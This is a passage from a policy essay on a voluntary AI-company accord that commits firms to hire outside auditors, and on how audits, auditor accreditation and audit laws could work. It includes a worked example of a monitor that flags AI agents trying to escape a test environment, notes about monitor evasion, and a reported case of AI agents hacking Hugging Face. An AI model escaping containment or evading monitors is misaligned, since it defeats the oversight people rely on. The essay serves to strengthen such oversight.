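| January 2027 | Adopted minimum standards of its own for these controls |
| January 2027 | If possible, convened independent directors to check that it is keeping its promises |

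These commitments are also voluntary, and they include no date by which an auditor must finish.

The order of the deadlines could cause trouble. A company may hire its auditor a month before it has the standards she will audit against. She might then help write them, and Desai argues that a firm's objectivity deserves scrutiny if it helped design the controls it reviews. She could avoid this by pointing out when a draft standard is too vague to test and leaving the company to rewrite it. The board committee could also hold its January meeting before the auditor has found anything, and the directors would then have to rely on what managers told them.

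The word "hire" poses a smaller problem because METR, which has done some of the deepest reviews of these companies, accepts no money from them. A company that wanted METR as its reviewer would have to persuade the White House that an unpaid reviewer counts as hired.

### Two audits of the same control

Suppose a company tests its AI agents in a closed environment, and a monitor raises an alert whenever it detects an agent trying to get out. The monitor raises 34 alerts in a month. An auditor reads the company's policy on alerts, confirms that staff reviewed all 34 within a day, and reports that the control works.

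A second auditor plants 200 escape attempts without telling the staff who run the monitor. The monitor catches 170 of them, or 85 percent. If real attempts are as easy to spot as hers, 34 alerts imply about 40 attempts (34 ÷ 0.85), so the monitor missed about six. The first auditor could not have found those six in the records, because nobody knew about them. But real attempts may be subtler than the ones the second auditor planted, in which case the monitor missed more than six.

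Either audit would satisfy the December commitment. Desai makes the same point about the accord, which does not define who may do an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Wheeler objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The government or the companies could fill each gap in a way that encourages either kind of audit.

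| What is undefined | An answer that leads to a paper check | An answer that leads to a test |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Any firm already accredited to certify management systems | A team that has found faults deliberately hidden in a model or a control |
| What independence means | The auditor signs a statement that she has no conflicts | An outside body assigns the auditor, and another team repeats some of her tests |
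| Who sets the scope | The company lists the controls to examine | The auditor chooses, starting with past incidents |
| What the company publishes | A statement that an audit took place | The number of tests and failures, and what the audit left out |
| What follows a bad finding | The company writes a plan to fix the problem | The auditor repeats the failed test, and the company delays the release until it passes |

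Some answers in the last column would be expensive, and a company with no legal duty to choose them has little reason to do so unless its rivals do too. The accord commits the companies to meet regularly and establish standards and best practices. At those meetings, they could agree on demanding tests or only on the minimum that all six would accept.

### Who should approve the auditors

People at two audit firms have asked for rules. Desai, who runs Schellman, wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their conflicts and methods, and independent checks on the quality of their work. She also thinks the job needs the expertise of both technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how people attack them, and assurance professionals, who know how to examine controls and evidence. Neither background qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system.

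In *I audit tech companies for a living*, a 2026 Federal News Network commentary, Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN calls for rules for auditors like him. He argues that a credible market protects the public and also keeps careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Gujarat's pollution audits support this, since plants there could buy a report for less than it cost to take the measurements.

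Both firms would gain from such rules. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, and A-LIGN offers SOC 2 and ISO 42001 audits, according to its staff profile *Patrick Sullivan*. Their argument could still be right, but it matters which qualifications the rules would recognise. Rules that rewarded years of certifying management systems might shut out METR, whose staff have broken through companies' monitoring, and let in firms that have never tried to do so. Desai herself warns that assurance could become too expensive for smaller developers.

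Deborah Raji, a computer scientist who studies AI auditing, proposed a more complete system in 2021. *Radical Proposal*, published by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes its three parts. A national system would collect reports of harmful incidents to help decide what to audit first. An independent board would certify auditors, set their standards and oversee their work. Certified auditors would get access to companies' data through a regulator, so they would not need an invitation.

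Raji and her colleagues returned to the subject in *Outsider Oversight*, which draws lessons from audits of companies' social and environmental records. They warn that conflicts of interest can spoil an audit, that an unclear scope can make it unfocused and expensive, and that a company may ignore the result. Even a well-executed audit can serve the company's purposes, which they say has happened with hiring software.

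An oversight board could bar auditors with conflicts of interest and require a minimum scope, but it would need further powers to make an AI company act on a report or to stop the company from advertising a narrow report as proof of safety.

The board's own certification could also become a paperwork check if it certifies auditors on their degrees and training hours, then inspects their files to see whether every form is there. It could instead give applicants a model with 20 hidden faults, certify those who find enough of them, and later repeat a sample of their tests, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. It would have to change the faults often, or applicants would learn to find only those.

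Consumer Reports (2022), the American consumer organisation, suggested dividing the work between existing agencies. It called for mandatory audits of algorithms with significant legal effects, conducted by government agencies or by private firms accredited through a process the agencies specify. The housing department, for instance, would design the audit for algorithms covered by fair housing law. It already knows what housing discrimination looks like, which is an advantage over a general board. But this approach suits frontier developers less well, because no such agency is clearly responsible for an AI agent that breaks out of a test environment.

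### What happens after a bad finding

Under the accord, the auditor's findings go to the board committee, which could be useful. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity for months before its agents hacked Hugging Face. An auditor who interviewed those staff could have taken their warning straight to the directors. The committee would still have to act on the warning, and directors may hesitate to delay a product that investors are waiting for.

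Desai describes a likely dispute in which an evaluator finds a serious security flaw and the developer contests the finding or tries to narrow the scope. She wants the evaluator to stand by the evidence and explain the risk clearly. The developer would still make the final decision on whether to test further, fix the flaw or restrict the release.

Lawsuits might add pressure. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face hack, and quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who sees "robust legal liability" as part of the only way to reduce harm from AI. A company that had ignored a written warning from its auditor would look bad in court, which gives it a good reason to fix the problem but also to avoid getting the warning. Its lawyers might prefer a narrow audit and a vague report, much as some New York employers paid for bias audits and then declined to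 publish them.

Publishing audit results would make bad ones harder to hide, but full disclosure could help criminals exploit any flaw the auditor had found that was not yet fixed. The company could publish the number of tests and failures immediately and the technical details after fixing the flaw. In the monitor example, reporting that it caught 170 of 200 attempts would give customers useful information without helping hackers much.

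### Audit duties in law

State legislators have considered requiring audits but left them out of the final laws. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have made developers of the largest models hire an outside auditor every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. An early version of the law he signed in 2025, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, would have required yearly audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. They probably wanted to avoid another veto, though Newsom's main stated objection to the 2024 bill was its focus on the largest models, not its audits. New York's legislators also dropped an audit requirement from the RAISE Act, their law on frontier AI.

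The California law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, including how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks. An official could check that a company described its arrangements accurately without learning whether the outsiders tested anything important.

Duball reports that states have since focused on narrower subjects, such as chatbots and automated decisions. When the companies signed the accord, Congress was deadlocked. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological progress had made the proposals in an earlier House AI report obsolete.

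By December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, none of which has become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published by Transformer, compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would station government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintentional harm their models do to others. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

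Government evaluators would not depend on the company for their next contract, and a bad finding could stop a release. Those are large advantages over the accord, but they don't guarantee good testing. An official who has to approve or reject a model by a deadline may want a list of required documents, because a rejection based on a missing document is easier to defend in court than one based on a judgement about risk. The company would then have a strong reason to produce the documents.

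A legal duty to audit could also come too early, since writing today's tests into law could turn them into a formality. *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* welcomed the growth of audits in 2022 but called the algorithmic audit "ill-defined and inexact". Cotra's objection that evaluators haven't agreed on how to measure the most serious risks applies to mandatory audits too, though she wasn't arguing against them.

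Waiting also has a drawback, because six companies are already hiring auditors on terms they negotiate themselves. A law could set the rules for auditors' independence and right to evidence now, and let a regulator revise the tests every year. The regulator could use reports of new incidents to identify dangers the old tests had missed.
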